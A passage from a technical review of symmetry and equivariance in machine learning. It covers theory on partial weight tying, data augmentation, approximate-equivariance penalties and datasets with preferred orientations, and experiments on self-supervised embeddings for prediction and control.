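The bounds hold even when the data have no symmetry, because they compare training error with test error. A false symmetry hurts by raising the training error. Petrache and Trivedi bound this increase separately, and their bound grows with λ, the fraction of the group that the model respects. With ε = 0, the sum of the two bounds has a single minimum in λ. Only the generalisation bound depends on n, so the minimising λ falls as data accumulate. But this is the minimum of an upper bound, and Petrache and Trivedi don't expect its location to be sharp.

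### A model with an exact answer

Mohammad and colleagues replaced the bounds with an exact calculation in their ring model. Each signal consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The target is the sum of a circulant matrix with Frobenius norm 1 and a matrix with Frobenius norm ε that breaks the shift symmetry, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Each candidate layer respects k of the d shifts, where k divides d, and has d²/k free weights, so the candidates range from a dense layer at k = 1 to a convolution at k = d.

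Each layer has two main sources of excess error. One is the part of the target that the layer can't represent. The other is the cost of estimating its weights from noisy data, about σ² per weight divided by n. For the convolution the total is ε² + σ²d/n, and for the dense layer it is σ²d²/n. Setting them equal gives

n* = σ² d(d − 1) / ε².

The convolution performs better than the dense layer below n* examples and worse above it. For d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives n* = 3,300. In 40 simulated datasets, the median crossover was 3,357.

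The fit is worse for large violations. At ε = 0.8 the formula gives 52 and the simulation gave 70. Replacing n with Elesedy and Zaidi's n − d − 1 for the dense layer raises the prediction to about 65, which removes much of the difference. The discrepancy at d = 16 and ε = 0.2, where the formula gives 1,500 but the simulation gave about 990, is harder to explain. Mohammad and colleagues attribute it to a small correction term, discussed below, but that term changes the convolution's error by roughly 0.1% at this sample size and doesn't affect the dense layer.

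### Why partial weight tying rarely wins

If a symmetry is only partly true and its violation has no particular structure, a layer between the two extremes is never the best choice in this model. The table shows the sum of the two main sources of excess error, in thousandths, for d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Shifts respected | Free weights | 1,000 examples | 3,300 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
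| 1 (dense) | 144 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 72 | 23.5 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 36 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 12 (convolution) | 12 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 10.3 |

The convolution removes 132 of the dense layer's weights, and an unstructured violation of the symmetry spreads evenly over the 132 directions that the convolution forbids. A layer that respects two shifts removes 72 weights, or 55% of the 132, and on average it also forbids 55% of the violation. Each extra weight is therefore equally worth estimating, so the intermediate layers always fall between the convolution and the dense layer in error. At 3,300 examples, all the layers have the same error.

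A correction term breaks the tie. The part of the target that a layer can't represent acts as extra noise during fitting, which adds an error proportional to u(1 − u)/n, where u = 1/k. This term is concave, as the paper's appendices state, although the main text calls it convex. A concave term raises the error of the intermediate layers, and a straight line plus a concave curve is always lowest at one end, whereas a convex term could have put the lowest error in the middle. According to measurements in the last appendix, the term is also about a tenth of the size stated in the main text. In simulations over a grid of 60 combinations of sample size and violation, the best layer was always the convolution or the dense layer.

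Intermediate layers become useful when the violation has a structure that they can represent. Mohammad and colleagues built a target by adding two parts to a circulant matrix. One part, of size 0.35, respects only the shifts by 0, 3, 6 and 9 places, and the other, of size 0.08, doesn't respect those shifts. Their printed formula for the resulting violations is reversed, since it gives the convolution no violation, so this report uses the measured values. The squared violation was 0.129 for the convolution, 0.0064 for the layer that respects those four shifts and zero for the dense layer. The four-shift layer has only 24 more weights than the convolution, yet they capture 95% of the squared violation, compared with the 18% they would capture if the violation were unstructured.

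These values imply that the four-shift layer should perform best between about 49 and 4,200 examples. In the simulations, the convolution was best up to about 50 examples, the four-shift layer from 80 to 2,500, and the dense layer from 5,000. Partial tying has to match the remaining symmetry, and a layer equivariant to six shifts (by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 places) did not help because its squared violation was 0.128, almost the same as the convolution's.

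The paper also tested small two-layer tanh networks with σ = 0.3. At ε = 0.4, the symmetric network had the lower error at 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) and the higher error at 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). The crossover therefore also occurs in a nonlinear network, but between 800 and 3,200 examples, whereas the linear formula gives about 74. Applying the formula to real data would also require estimating ε, which Mohammad and colleagues call an open problem.

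### Learning a known symmetry by augmentation

If the designer knows the symmetry, data augmentation can teach it to an ordinary network. Gerken and Kessel proved that the mean prediction of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks trained this way is exactly equivariant. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, extended the result to networks of any width, to any compact group and to stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation.

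The argument pairs each network with a copy whose weights have been transformed. In the architectures studied, transforming a network's input has the same effect as transforming its weights in a certain way and then transforming its output. On fully augmented data, a network and its transformed copy have the same loss, so gradient descent changes their weights in corresponding ways and the second remains a transformed copy of the first. If the random starting weights make both equally likely, their departures from symmetry cancel when averaged over starting weights. This holds on all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

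The theorem requires that, for every network the architecture can represent, it can also represent that network's transformed twin. A convolutional network with a lopsided filter shape fails this condition for quarter turns, because a rotated filter no longer fits the shape. Nordenfors and Flinth proved that no choice of actions on the hidden layers makes such a network satisfy the condition. The theorem also holds throughout training, including before the first step, so even an untrained ensemble is exactly equivariant. Exact equivariance of the ensemble's average is therefore no evidence that the ensemble is accurate. Most individual members are not equivariant at any time.

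Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead train one probability distribution over weights and average the predictions of networks drawn from it. They prove that if the initial distribution and the prior (the distribution that training penalises departures from) are both symmetric, gradient descent on augmented data keeps the trained distribution symmetric, provided the group acts on its parameters by distance-preserving matrices. If the prior isn't symmetric, its influence on the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. Averaging over T sampled networks instead of the whole distribution adds an equivariance error that shrinks like 1/√T.

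Training that keeps a symmetric distribution symmetric may not make an asymmetric one symmetric, and a small disturbance may be enough to move the distribution away from symmetry. Dong and colleagues tried three ways of making the distribution symmetric, either at the start or during training, on 5,000 images of clothing in four orientations each. The most accurate method trains a small network and then fills a larger one with rotated copies of its filters. It reached 80.4% accuracy, against 79.0% for augmentation alone, with standard deviations of about half a percentage point over five runs. The other two methods made predictions more consistent across rotations but slightly reduced accuracy, to 78.6% and 78.4%.

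These results used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a common optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight, making the distribution symmetric earlier led to less symmetric predictions. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the separate step sizes. That can't be the whole explanation, because a quarter turn only permutes a filter's weights, and step sizes that depend on each weight's own history permute with them.

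Chen and Zhu studied linear networks on two-class problems that an invariant linear rule can separate. If the group acts by distance-preserving matrices, an equivariant network trained on the original data and a dense network trained with augmentation on all transformed copies converge to the same classifier, which is the invariant rule with the widest margin between the classes.

The condition on the matrices is necessary. Chen and Zhu give an example with a single training point (1, 2) and a transformation that sends (u, v) to (−u, 2u + v). The equivariant network learns to weight the two coordinates equally, which is invariant because −u + 2u + v = u + v. The dense network, trained on (1, 2) and its transformed copy (−1, 4), learns the weights (0.2, 0.4), which are not invariant.

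Their bound on the equivariant network's error depends on the length of the longest orbit average, whereas the dense network's bound depends on the length of the longest input. For the list (0, 5, 1, 7) under cyclic shifts, the input has length 8.7 and the average, (3.25, 3.25, 3.25, 3.25), has length 6.5. If all inputs were like this, the equivariant network would need 56% as many examples as the dense network to reach the same value of the bound's main term, although the group has four elements. The architecture gives no advantage if every input is already invariant.

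### Learning an unknown symmetry from examples

Augmentation requires someone to specify the symmetry. It is harder for a network to infer the symmetry from some classes and apply it to others. Perin and Deny (2024) tested this in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, using handwritten digits in eight orientations. The training set contained nine digits in every orientation and the tenth in every orientation except upright. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing orientation than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, but adding more intermediate angles did.

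Their explanation uses the result that an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like a kernel method. Take two classes with the labels +1 and −1, each consisting of one object in N poses, and arrange all 2N poses on a ring with the classes alternating. If similarity depends only on the distance around the ring, the similarity matrix is circulant. Leaving out one pose and predicting its label then gives the error

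(1/λ_alt) / (mean of 1/λ),

where the λ are the matrix's eigenvalues, one for each wave around the ring, and λ_alt belongs to the wave that alternates between +1 and −1, as the labels do. An error above 1 puts the pose in the wrong class.

Suppose each class has two poses. Each pose has similarity 1 to itself, a to both poses of the other class and b to the other pose of its own class. If a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the prediction for a missing pose labelled +1 is −1.5, an error of 2.5. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the error is 0.57 and the classification is correct. The outcome depends on which known poses are most similar to the missing one. The other class appears in every pose, but the network doesn't use it to learn what rotation does.

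Building a symmetry into a network helps it generalise if the symmetry matches the task. A convolutional network that averages its features over all positions gives every shifted copy of an image the same features, so it classifies unseen shifts with zero error. The same network had low but nonzero error on unseen rotations. A convolutional network without the averaging failed on unseen shifts.

Applying the formula to real digits requires some approximation because their poses don't alternate evenly. Perin and Deny averaged the similarity matrix along its diagonals, and the resulting errors still tracked those of the kernel method for fully connected networks. The averaging worked less well for the network that pools over positions.

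### What carries over to large networks

Elesedy and Zaidi's identity applies to a network of any size, but it compares the network with its own group average, not with a separately trained equivariant network. Two separately trained networks may differ in quality for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Under the identity's assumptions, the possible gain from averaging is half the mean squared equivariance error on the test distribution. Researchers can therefore measure the gain for a trained network, but no theorem here predicts it before training. If a large network learns to be nearly equivariant, averaging would improve it little.

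The results about gradient descent also do not cover the usual case of one nonlinear network trained for a finite time. Nordenfors and Flinth describe an average over infinitely many training runs. Chen and Zhu describe the limit of infinitely long training in linear networks and warn that convergence may be extremely slow. Perin and Deny's theory keeps the similarity measure fixed throughout training, but they cite work by Fort and colleagues showing that in finite networks it changes rapidly during the first few epochs and becomes better suited to the task. Perin and Deny's experiments with small networks still agree with their theory, but a large network pretrained on varied images may start with a similarity measure that already groups different views of an object.

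All these theorems are also stated in terms of the number of training examples and place no limit on computation. Developers of large models often have plenty of data but a fixed amount of compute, and none of the proofs shows which kind of network makes better use of that compute.

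## Supervised experiments comparing built-in symmetry, penalties and augmentation

Comparing an equivariant network with an ordinary one rarely isolates the effect of symmetry, because the two usually differ in other ways. The equivariant network may have fewer weights, do more computation per example or use different nonlinear layers. Small experiments on labelled data can remove these differences, since the experimenter can choose a task with exactly known symmetry or break the symmetry on purpose.

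### A control that averages over the wrong rotations

Ahmed Adly's *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* uses points in a ring-shaped region of the plane. A point at angle θ is positive if cos(nθ) is above zero. The positive points therefore form n evenly spaced sectors, and rotating the plane by 1/n of a full turn changes no label. Adly varied n from 1 to 12 and flipped 5% of the labels at random.

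Five models share the same small network, with 1,185 weights. The ordinary model uses the network unchanged, and a second adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits flexibility. The equivariant model runs the network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs, which makes the prediction invariant. The fourth model, the control, does the same with rotations 0.7 times as large. For n = 4, it averages over turns of 0, 63, 126 and 189 degrees instead of 0, 90, 180 and 270. The fifth uses a kind of augmentation.

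Adly tried training sets of 50 to 6,400 points, doubling the size each time. The table gives the smallest size at which at least three of five training runs reached 80% accuracy.

| Petals (n) | Equivariant | Ordinary | Weight decay | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
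| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | never | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | never | never |

With three to eight petals, the model with the wrong rotations needed 4 to 16 times as many points as the ordinary model, and with twelve it never reached the target. The two averaging models have the same number of weights, use the same number of copies and do the same amount of computation, so the gap between them comes from the choice of rotations. Weight decay didn't help either, which suggests that the equivariant model's advantage doesn't come only from limiting the network.

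Averaging over the wrong rotations probably does harm because it shrinks the pattern in the labels, which follow a wave with n peaks around the circle. Averaging over the correct rotations leaves this wave intact and removes every wave whose number of peaks isn't a multiple of n. For n between 3 and 12, averaging over the wrong rotations shrinks the label wave to between 10% and 18% of its height, so the network has to produce a much taller wave to compensate.

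The wrong rotations also don't form a group, because two turns of 126 degrees make 252 degrees, which isn't in the set. The averaged output is therefore generally not invariant to any rotation. The control measures how much a misaligned average hurts performance, which may differ from the effect of building in a false symmetry exactly.

### The exchange rate between symmetry and data

In the best case in theory, a group of n elements cuts the data requirement n-fold. In this task, however, the petals also get narrower as n grows, so every model needs more data. Adly therefore divided the ordinary model's requirement by the equivariant model's and fitted a line to the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of n. The slope was 1.28, against a predicted 1. With twelve petals the ratio was 16, against a predicted 12, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 32 because the training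 sets double in size at each step.

The uncertainty around 1.28 is large. Resampling the seven group sizes gives a 95% interval from 0.92 to 2.05. A smaller replication with new random seeds gave a slope of only about 0.5. Resampling both the group sizes and the training runs in that replication gives an interval from −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero but isn't an error bar around 1.28. The replication's slope also depended on the accuracy target, falling from 0.96 at a target of 70% to 0.14 at 85%. Another run used more closely spaced training-set sizes but only three group sizes. Its slope was −0.82, with an interval from −4.82 to 1.71, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

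The result for the wrong rotations is firmer in one respect, since the slopes of the equivariant model and the control differed by 1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26. The control's slope relative to the ordinary model was −0.77, but its interval, from −1.93 to 1.48, includes zero. The evidence that the wrong average is worse than no average is therefore limited to that point estimate and the sample counts, where the ordinary model did better at every n from 3 upwards.

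Adly calls the study exploratory. It has five seeds per setting and no external pre-registration, and Adly chose the relative slope only after the planned analysis failed. In the replication, the equivariant model still needed fewer points than the ordinary one at every n from 3 upwards, though the saving was only twofold with twelve petals. The equivariant model saves examples but not computation, because it runs the network n times on each point.

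### Augmentation that repeats the equivariant computation

Adly's fifth model received all n rotated copies of each point during training but only one orientation at test time. With three or more petals, it never reached the target. In the replication, Adly also tested a version that averaged the outputs over the rotations at test time. Its accuracy was identical to the equivariant model's after every pass through the data in all 245 pairs of training runs.

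The two models matched because they do the same computation. Adly's augmented model averages the n outputs and then computes the loss from the average, as the equivariant model does in training. If both start from the same weights, they have the same weights after every step. They could then differ only in how they are tested, and averaging at test time removes that difference too. The models are equivalent because the averaging happens at the final output, so the result would not hold for a group convolutional network, whose hidden layers are also equivariant.

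Ordinary augmentation instead computes a loss for each copy separately. Suppose the network's outputs for two copies of a positive point are 5 and −3. Their average is 1, so the point counts as correctly classified under Adly's loss, although the second output is wrong. Ordinary augmentation penalises that output. It therefore shrinks the remainder in the earlier split of a function into its group average and a remainder, while Adly's version leaves the remainder unchanged. The failure with a single orientation at test time is therefore weak evidence against ordinary augmentation.

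*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) provides a better test of augmentation. Wang trained small world models, networks that predict the embedding of a scene's next state, on a limited range of orientations and tested them on the rest. Without augmentation, an ordinary network's error in the worst unseen orientation was 12.7 times its error in the training orientations in two dimensions, and 17.2 times in three. Augmentation with the whole group of rotations reduced the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.46.

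The ratio for the equivariant model had to be 1.00, and it was, because rotating the data can't change the error, whatever the weights, if the encoder and predictor are equivariant and the group acts on the embeddings by distance-preserving matrices. Wang therefore treats the 1.00 as a check on the code. The error can still be large, even though it is the same at every orientation. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's squared error was 43% of the error from predicting no change, and the larger ordinary network did at least as well on familiar orientations.

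### Residual pathways and multitask losses

Real tasks often have only approximate symmetry. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) introduced an influential method for such cases. Each layer is the sum of an equivariant matrix A and an unrestricted matrix B, and training adds the penalty ‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²). *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) gives the penalty in the same form and describes B as the residual pathway, which should play only a minor part.

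Both A and B can contribute to the equivariant part of the total matrix A + B. The smallest possible penalty on that part, over all ways of splitting it between them, is its squared size divided by 2(σ_a² + σ_b²). Only B can contribute the part that breaks the symmetry, and the penalty on that part is its squared size divided by 2σ_b². Finzi and colleagues set σ_a² = 100,000 and σ_b² = 1 in their simulated mechanical tasks, so the penalty on a symmetry-breaking weight is about 100,000 times the penalty on an equivariant weight of the same size. Training can still produce symmetry-breaking weights if they reduce the error on the data enough.

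Finzi and colleagues tested the method on the mechanical tasks. When the symmetry was exact, the method did about as well as a strictly equivariant network. When a disturbance such as wind on a double pendulum made the symmetry approximate, it did better than both the strict network and an ordinary one. When they imposed a group that was too large, the strict network failed and the method matched the ordinary network.

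On CIFAR-10 image classification, a fully connected network had an error of 37.6%, the same network with a penalty favouring convolutions had 12.6%, and a convolutional network had 12.0%. The first two can represent the same functions, so the drop from 37.6% to 12.6% comes from the penalty alone. But the penalty favoured convolutions with three-by-three filters, so it rewarded locality as well as shift equivariance, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

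The method can also make predictions worse. When Finzi and colleagues predicted the movements of simulated robots 100 steps ahead, it cut the relative error from 3.9% to 2.75% for a swimming robot but raised it from 16% to 20% for a four-legged one.

Elhag and colleagues, whose multitask loss adds a weighted term for transformed examples, compared several such methods on motion capture. The task is to predict a person's later body position from initial positions and velocities, with 200 training examples. Gravity makes the vertical direction special, so the motion isn't symmetric under all rotations in space. On running, a strictly equivariant network had an error of 57.4, in the paper's units, and an ordinary network with no built-in symmetry had an error of 39.6. The errors were 34.2 with residual pathways, 33.0 with the 2023 penalty and 32.6 with the multitask loss, which are too close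 to rank. Augmentation with all rotations gave 40.2, no better than the ordinary network.

On walking, the strictly equivariant Transformers had about twice the error of the ordinary Transformer, and the one trained with the multitask loss had only slightly lower error than the ordinary one (4.95 versus 5.21). None of these Transformers was equivariant only to rotations about the vertical axis, the symmetry that gravity preserves. The results therefore show that equivariance to too large a group increases error, but not whether equivariance to the right group would help.

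In a simulation of bodies moving under gravity, where the symmetry is exact, increasing the weight of the symmetry term lowered the prediction error. But one exactly equivariant network, the SE(3)-Transformer, did slightly worse than an ordinary Transformer with augmentation. Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, argue that enforcing equivariance can make training harder even on fully symmetric data. An equivariant network's worse performance therefore doesn't show that the data lack the symmetry.

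### Penalising a layer's weights instead of its predictions

Berndt and Stühmer, in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation*, apply the earlier split into group average and remainder to each layer's weight matrix W, for groups that act by distance-preserving matrices. With P(W) for the average, the loss includes

λ_G |P(W)|² + λ_⊥ |W − P(W)|²

for each layer. For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 1) and (5, 7), the penalty is 68λ_G + 16λ_⊥. If the two coefficients are equal, this is ordinary weight decay. Making λ_⊥ larger favours equivariance.

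For a convolutional layer with quarter turns, the program rotates the filter four times, permutes its orientation channels to match and averages the results. No finite sum is available for continuous rotations, so Berndt and Stühmer write the weights in terms of the irreducible blocks. The program deletes every weight that connects blocks of different types and averages the remaining weights within each block.

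The sampled output penalty described earlier needs an extra run of the network, gives a noisy estimate, and measures the error only on the inputs drawn. The projection penalty needs no inputs. If it is zero in every layer and the nonlinear layers are equivariant, the whole network is equivariant on every input.

The drawback is that the designer must prescribe how the group acts on every hidden layer, as for an equivariant architecture. A network can compute a perfectly symmetric function and still be penalised if its hidden neurons change places in a different pattern from the prescribed one.

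The direct comparison used 14,000 CT slices with simulated streaks from metal implants. Three different networks removed the streaks, and the table gives the quality of the restored images in decibels (higher is better).

| | ACDNet | DICDNet | OSCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 42.08 | 41.44 | 42.36 |
| Sampled penalty | 40.02 | 41.47 | 41.50 |
| Residual pathways | 37.12 | 39.42 | 39.45 |
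| Projection after training | 23.63 | 41.59 | 41.37 |
| Projection penalty | 42.68 | 41.52 | 41.88 |

The projection penalty beat the sampled one on all three networks, but compared with no penalty it helped one network, made almost no difference to another and hurt the third. The paper gives no error bars for this test. An appendix comparison lists the same matrix norm under two names, with scores 0.24 decibels apart, so gaps of that size are probably noise. On a second measure, structural similarity, the projection penalty did slightly better than no penalty on all three networks. It also slowed training by 13% to 34% at equal batch size, less than the sampled penalty did.

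"Projection after training" means training an ordinary network and then replacing each weight matrix with its equivariant part. This ruined ACDNet's performance. Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee doesn't apply here because it covers averaging the output of the whole network, and averaging each layer separately gives a different function.

Strictly equivariant baselines appear in two other tests. One used simulated smoke whose buoyancy varied from place to place, which broke the symmetry. In the rotation task, on regions absent from training, an ordinary convolutional network had an error of 1.10, a network with residual pathways 0.83 and a strictly equivariant network 0.76. A steerable network with loosened weight sharing reached 0.67, and adding the projection penalty lowered this to 0.58. Across ten such comparisons, the penalty lowered the error in six, left it unchanged in two and raised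 it by 0.01 in two. Berndt and Stühmer added the penalty only to networks that were already approximately equivariant, so these figures don't show how it affects an ordinary network.

In the other test, models classified three-dimensional medical images, and the group was rotations in space. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent and its number of weights.

| | Weights (millions) | Nodule | Synapse | Organ |
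|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 18.1 | 87.3 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| Strictly equivariant | 0.1 | 87.3 | 73.8 | 60.7 |
| Partially equivariant | 11.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 90.2 |
| Residual pathways | 18.3 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 93.6 |
| Projection penalty | 2.0 | 86.2 | 77.4 | 93.3 |

The projection penalty was close to the best method on all three datasets. Every other method except the partially equivariant network did badly on at least one. The penalty did well partly because its strength can be adjusted. Berndt and Stühmer tuned it on validation data and found that strong penalties worked best for Nodule and Synapse, and weak ones for Organ. They took the baseline scores from earlier work.

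The networks also differ greatly in size, so the strict network could have failed on Organ because it has only 0.1 million weights. But it tended to confuse left and right kidneys and left and right thigh bones, which suggests that the symmetry was the cause. Adly's design, which keeps the network fixed and changes only the rotations, would settle the question, but no one has run that control on these images.

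### When the data have a preferred orientation

Adly's points are spread evenly over all angles, which makes the task a fair test of the theory but the dataset unusual. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, measured how far standard datasets depart from this even spread. They rotated half of each dataset at random and trained a classifier to tell rotated examples from untouched ones. If the data have no preferred orientation, the classifier can't exceed 50% accuracy.

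For quarter turns of data that are always upright, the best possible score is 87.5%, because a random quarter turn leaves a quarter of the rotated half upright. The score for handwritten digits was 86.9%. With 3D rotations, it was 93.9% for ModelNet40, a set of computer models of everyday objects, and 98.3% for the molecules in QM9.

On ModelNet40, an object classification task, an ordinary network trained and tested on objects in their original orientations reached 78.1% accuracy. An equivariant network reached 60.1%, and an ordinary network trained with rotation augmentation reached 62.0%. Both were less accurate even though rotating an object doesn't change its label, because orientation is a clue to the category and a model that treats all orientations alike can't use it. When Lawrence and colleagues rotated the test objects at random, the ordinary network trained without augmentation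 fell to 16.9%, while the one trained with augmentation stayed near 62%. Which model is better therefore depends on whether objects will appear in their standard orientations.

Averaging at test time can also reduce accuracy on such data. Suppose the group leaves one feature u unchanged and flips the sign of another, v, and v is almost always nearly equal to u in the data. If the correct answer is u, a fitted model may well predict (u + v)/2, which is accurate. Averaging over the sign flip removes v and leaves u/2. Elesedy and Zaidi's guarantee doesn't apply here, because an example with v flipped is much rarer than the original. For linear regression with more examples than features, Lawrence and colleagues prove that augmentation during training always helps, even when test-time averaging doesn't. With more features than examples, augmentation can hurt too.

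The results for molecules differed from those for objects. The task on QM7b, a dataset of small molecules that also have clear preferred orientations, was to predict the dipole moment, a vector that rotates with the molecule. Even on test molecules in their original orientations, augmentation cut the error from 100 to 52 thousandths of an atomic unit, and an equivariant network had an error of 41.

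One of the two explanations Lawrence and colleagues offer is that a molecule's orientation carries little information about its label. They trained a model to predict the label from the orientation alone and compared it with one given random orientations. The real orientations improved accuracy by a factor of 1.41 on ModelNet40, but reduced the error by only about 2% to 5% on QM9 and 3% on the QM7b dipoles. When they turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along one axis, the real orientations reduced the error by a factor of 3.54, and an ordinary network then beat the equivariant one.

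The other explanation is that small groups of atoms recur in many orientations within and across molecules, even if whole molecules don't. When the researchers cut QM9 molecules into such neighbourhoods, the classifier's score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. An equivariant network that works on neighbourhoods could benefit from this variety, though the researchers haven't shown that it is the cause.

Preferred orientations may also explain a result from Elhag and colleagues, who trained networks to predict the motion of eight small molecules from 500 examples each. Augmentation raised the error on benzene from 26.1 to 110.9 and on toluene from 9.9 to 19.1, in the paper's units. They suggest that asymmetric molecules such as aspirin suit equivariant models less well, but the laws governing an isolated molecule treat all orientations alike, whatever its shape. In a revised version of the same dataset,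 Lawrence and colleagues found that the strength of the preferred orientation varies widely between molecules, and they suspect that the simulations' starting conditions and the molecules' structures are the causes. If the test examples share the training examples' orientations, augmentation makes a network learn orientations that never come up in the test. Testing the same networks on randomly rotated molecules would show which explanation is right.

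## Experiments on learned embeddings

In supervised tests, the labels determine how a network should treat an object's orientation. An embedding learned without labels has to be useful for tasks that were unknown during training. Researchers usually evaluate it by freezing the encoder and training a small model on its outputs. Testing whether a simple group action makes an embedding more useful requires changing only the action and keeping the data, the encoder and the method of preventing collapse fixed. Most published comparisons change several of these at once.

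### Pictures of SymReg's embeddings

Shakerinava and colleagues first examined their embeddings by eye. For the pendulum, each input is two consecutive frames, so it shows the angular velocity as well as the angle. The three-dimensional embeddings lie on a curved surface, with the angle changing around it and the angular velocity changing along it. The fastest swings in each direction are at opposite ends.

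The learned surface has a twist in the middle, although a plain cylinder would be the natural shape. Shakerinava and colleagues explain in a footnote to their preprint that the distance loss requires the twist. On a plain cylinder, pendulums swinging clockwise and anticlockwise move in opposite directions around the surface, so the distance between them changes. With the twist, both move in the same direction.

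Rotating the chair about each of three perpendicular axes traced a closed loop in a two-dimensional projection of the embedding. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images, did not produce comparable loops because its embedding collapsed for some axes.

The two-bump signal has 64 values and contains a rectangular and a triangular bump that can each shift around the ring. With the angle loss and four dimensions, the embedding changed smoothly as the triangle moved. In another test, the embedding had two blocks that each had to preserve distances. When the training data included shifts of one bump at a time, and each block had to be invariant to the other bump's shifts, each block encoded one bump. When both bumps always moved together, both blocks mixed the two positions.

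The distance loss can't prevent this mixing. Suppose one block encodes the sum of the two positions as an angle and the other encodes the triangle's position. The code is still injective, and any pair of shifts still rotates each block by a fixed angle, so the loss is zero.

The last picture shows embeddings for an agent that can turn or step forwards and backwards in a simulated room. One block had to follow the turns and ignore the steps, and the other had to do the reverse. No useful embedding can satisfy these requirements exactly, although the plots look sensible, with a ring for the heading and a smaller surface for the position. If the position block ignores turns, an agent facing north and one facing south at the same spot share a code. When both step forward, they end up in different places, but the distance loss still requires them to share a code. An accurate position code would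 separate them, so it fails the equivariance test from the proof about injective maps. The plotted embedding must therefore be a compromise between the loss terms.

### Predicting the next state of a game

Shakerinava and colleagues then trained an encoder with the distance loss on two Atari games, froze it, and trained a small network to predict the next state's embedding. They scored each prediction by ranking the embeddings of the true next state and randomly chosen states by distance from the prediction. "Hits at rank 1" is the percentage of predictions for which the true next state's embedding was closest.

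On Pong, SymReg scored 45.2 ± 3.4, a contrastive world model by Kipf and colleagues scored 36.5 ± 5.6, and a predictor built on an autoencoder's embeddings scored 23.8 ± 3.3. On Space Invaders, SymReg scored 54.2 ± 6.3 and the contrastive model 48.5 ± 7.0. SymReg's lead over the contrastive model was smaller on mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit when the true state ranks below first. SymReg scored 60.2 to the contrastive model's 56.2 on Pong, and 68.7 to 66.1 on Space Invaders.

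Only the 8.7-point gap on Pong is larger than the error ranges of both scores. The result fits the idea that a simple action makes the next state easier to predict, but the two models also differ in their losses and in how they train the predictor. The ranking compares distances within one embedding space, so it doesn't show whether that space contains everything a player needs to know.

### Learning to control from images

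In the control tests, a program learned from images to balance a pole (Inverted Pendulum), move a jointed arm to a target (Reacher) and propel a simulated swimmer (Swimmer). Shakerinava and colleagues pre-trained the encoders on the results of random moves. They then trained a controller with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while either freezing the encoder or fine-tuning it too.

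The table gives the average reward over ten episodes, within the first 30,000 steps for the pole and 100,000 for the other two tasks. Each entry is a mean and standard error over five random seeds. Higher rewards are better, so −10 is better than −11 on Reacher.

| Method | Inverted Pendulum | Reacher | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no pre-training | 500 ± 150 | −11 ± 2.5 | 25.6 ± 3.4 |
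| Autoencoder, frozen | 30 ± 15 | −13 ± 3.0 | 16 ± 3.9 |
| Equivariant self-supervision, frozen | 456 ± 190 | −14.8 ± 3.1 | 18 ± 4.5 |
| SymReg, frozen | 800 ± 180 | −14.5 ± 3.1 | 21 ± 4.1 |
| SymReg with a decoder, frozen | 600 ± 200 | −12.8 ± 2.7 | 19 ± 5.6 |
| Autoencoder, fine-tuned | 580 ± 130 | −11.5 ± 3.2 | 26 ± 4.3 |
| Equivariant self-supervision, fine-tuned | 710 ± 120 | −10 ± 2.6 | 27 ± 3.5 |
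| SymReg, fine-tuned | 950 ± 50 | −10 ± 3.4 | 31.5 ± 3.9 |

The clearest result is on Inverted Pendulum, where fine-tuned SymReg beat plain training by 450, about 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Its lead of 240 over equivariant self-supervision is about 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence with five seeds. On Reacher, the two methods tied. On Swimmer, SymReg's lead of 4.5 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 5. Plain training had no pre-training data, so part of SymReg's lead over it may come from the extra experience.

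On Reacher, SymReg's frozen encoder scored lower than the frozen autoencoder. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that the embedding captured what the agent's moves change and neglected the small target, which the moves don't affect. The losses are consistent with this explanation. The distance loss can be zero whether or not the embedding records the target's position, because a coordinate that no move changes doesn't affect the comparison. Only the barrier separates two images that differ in the target alone, and it rises slowly as their embeddings approach each other: shrinking the gap a thousandfold adds only about 7 to that pair's barrier term. An embedding can therefore be injective, and so equivariant, while recording the target too faintly for a controller to use.

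The scores don't establish that this happened, though, because the gap of 1.5 is about half of either standard error. Adding a decoder, which has to keep the target to reconstruct the image, raised the frozen score from −14.5 to −12.8. Shakerinava and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but it is also within the noise. Fine-tuning removed the deficit.

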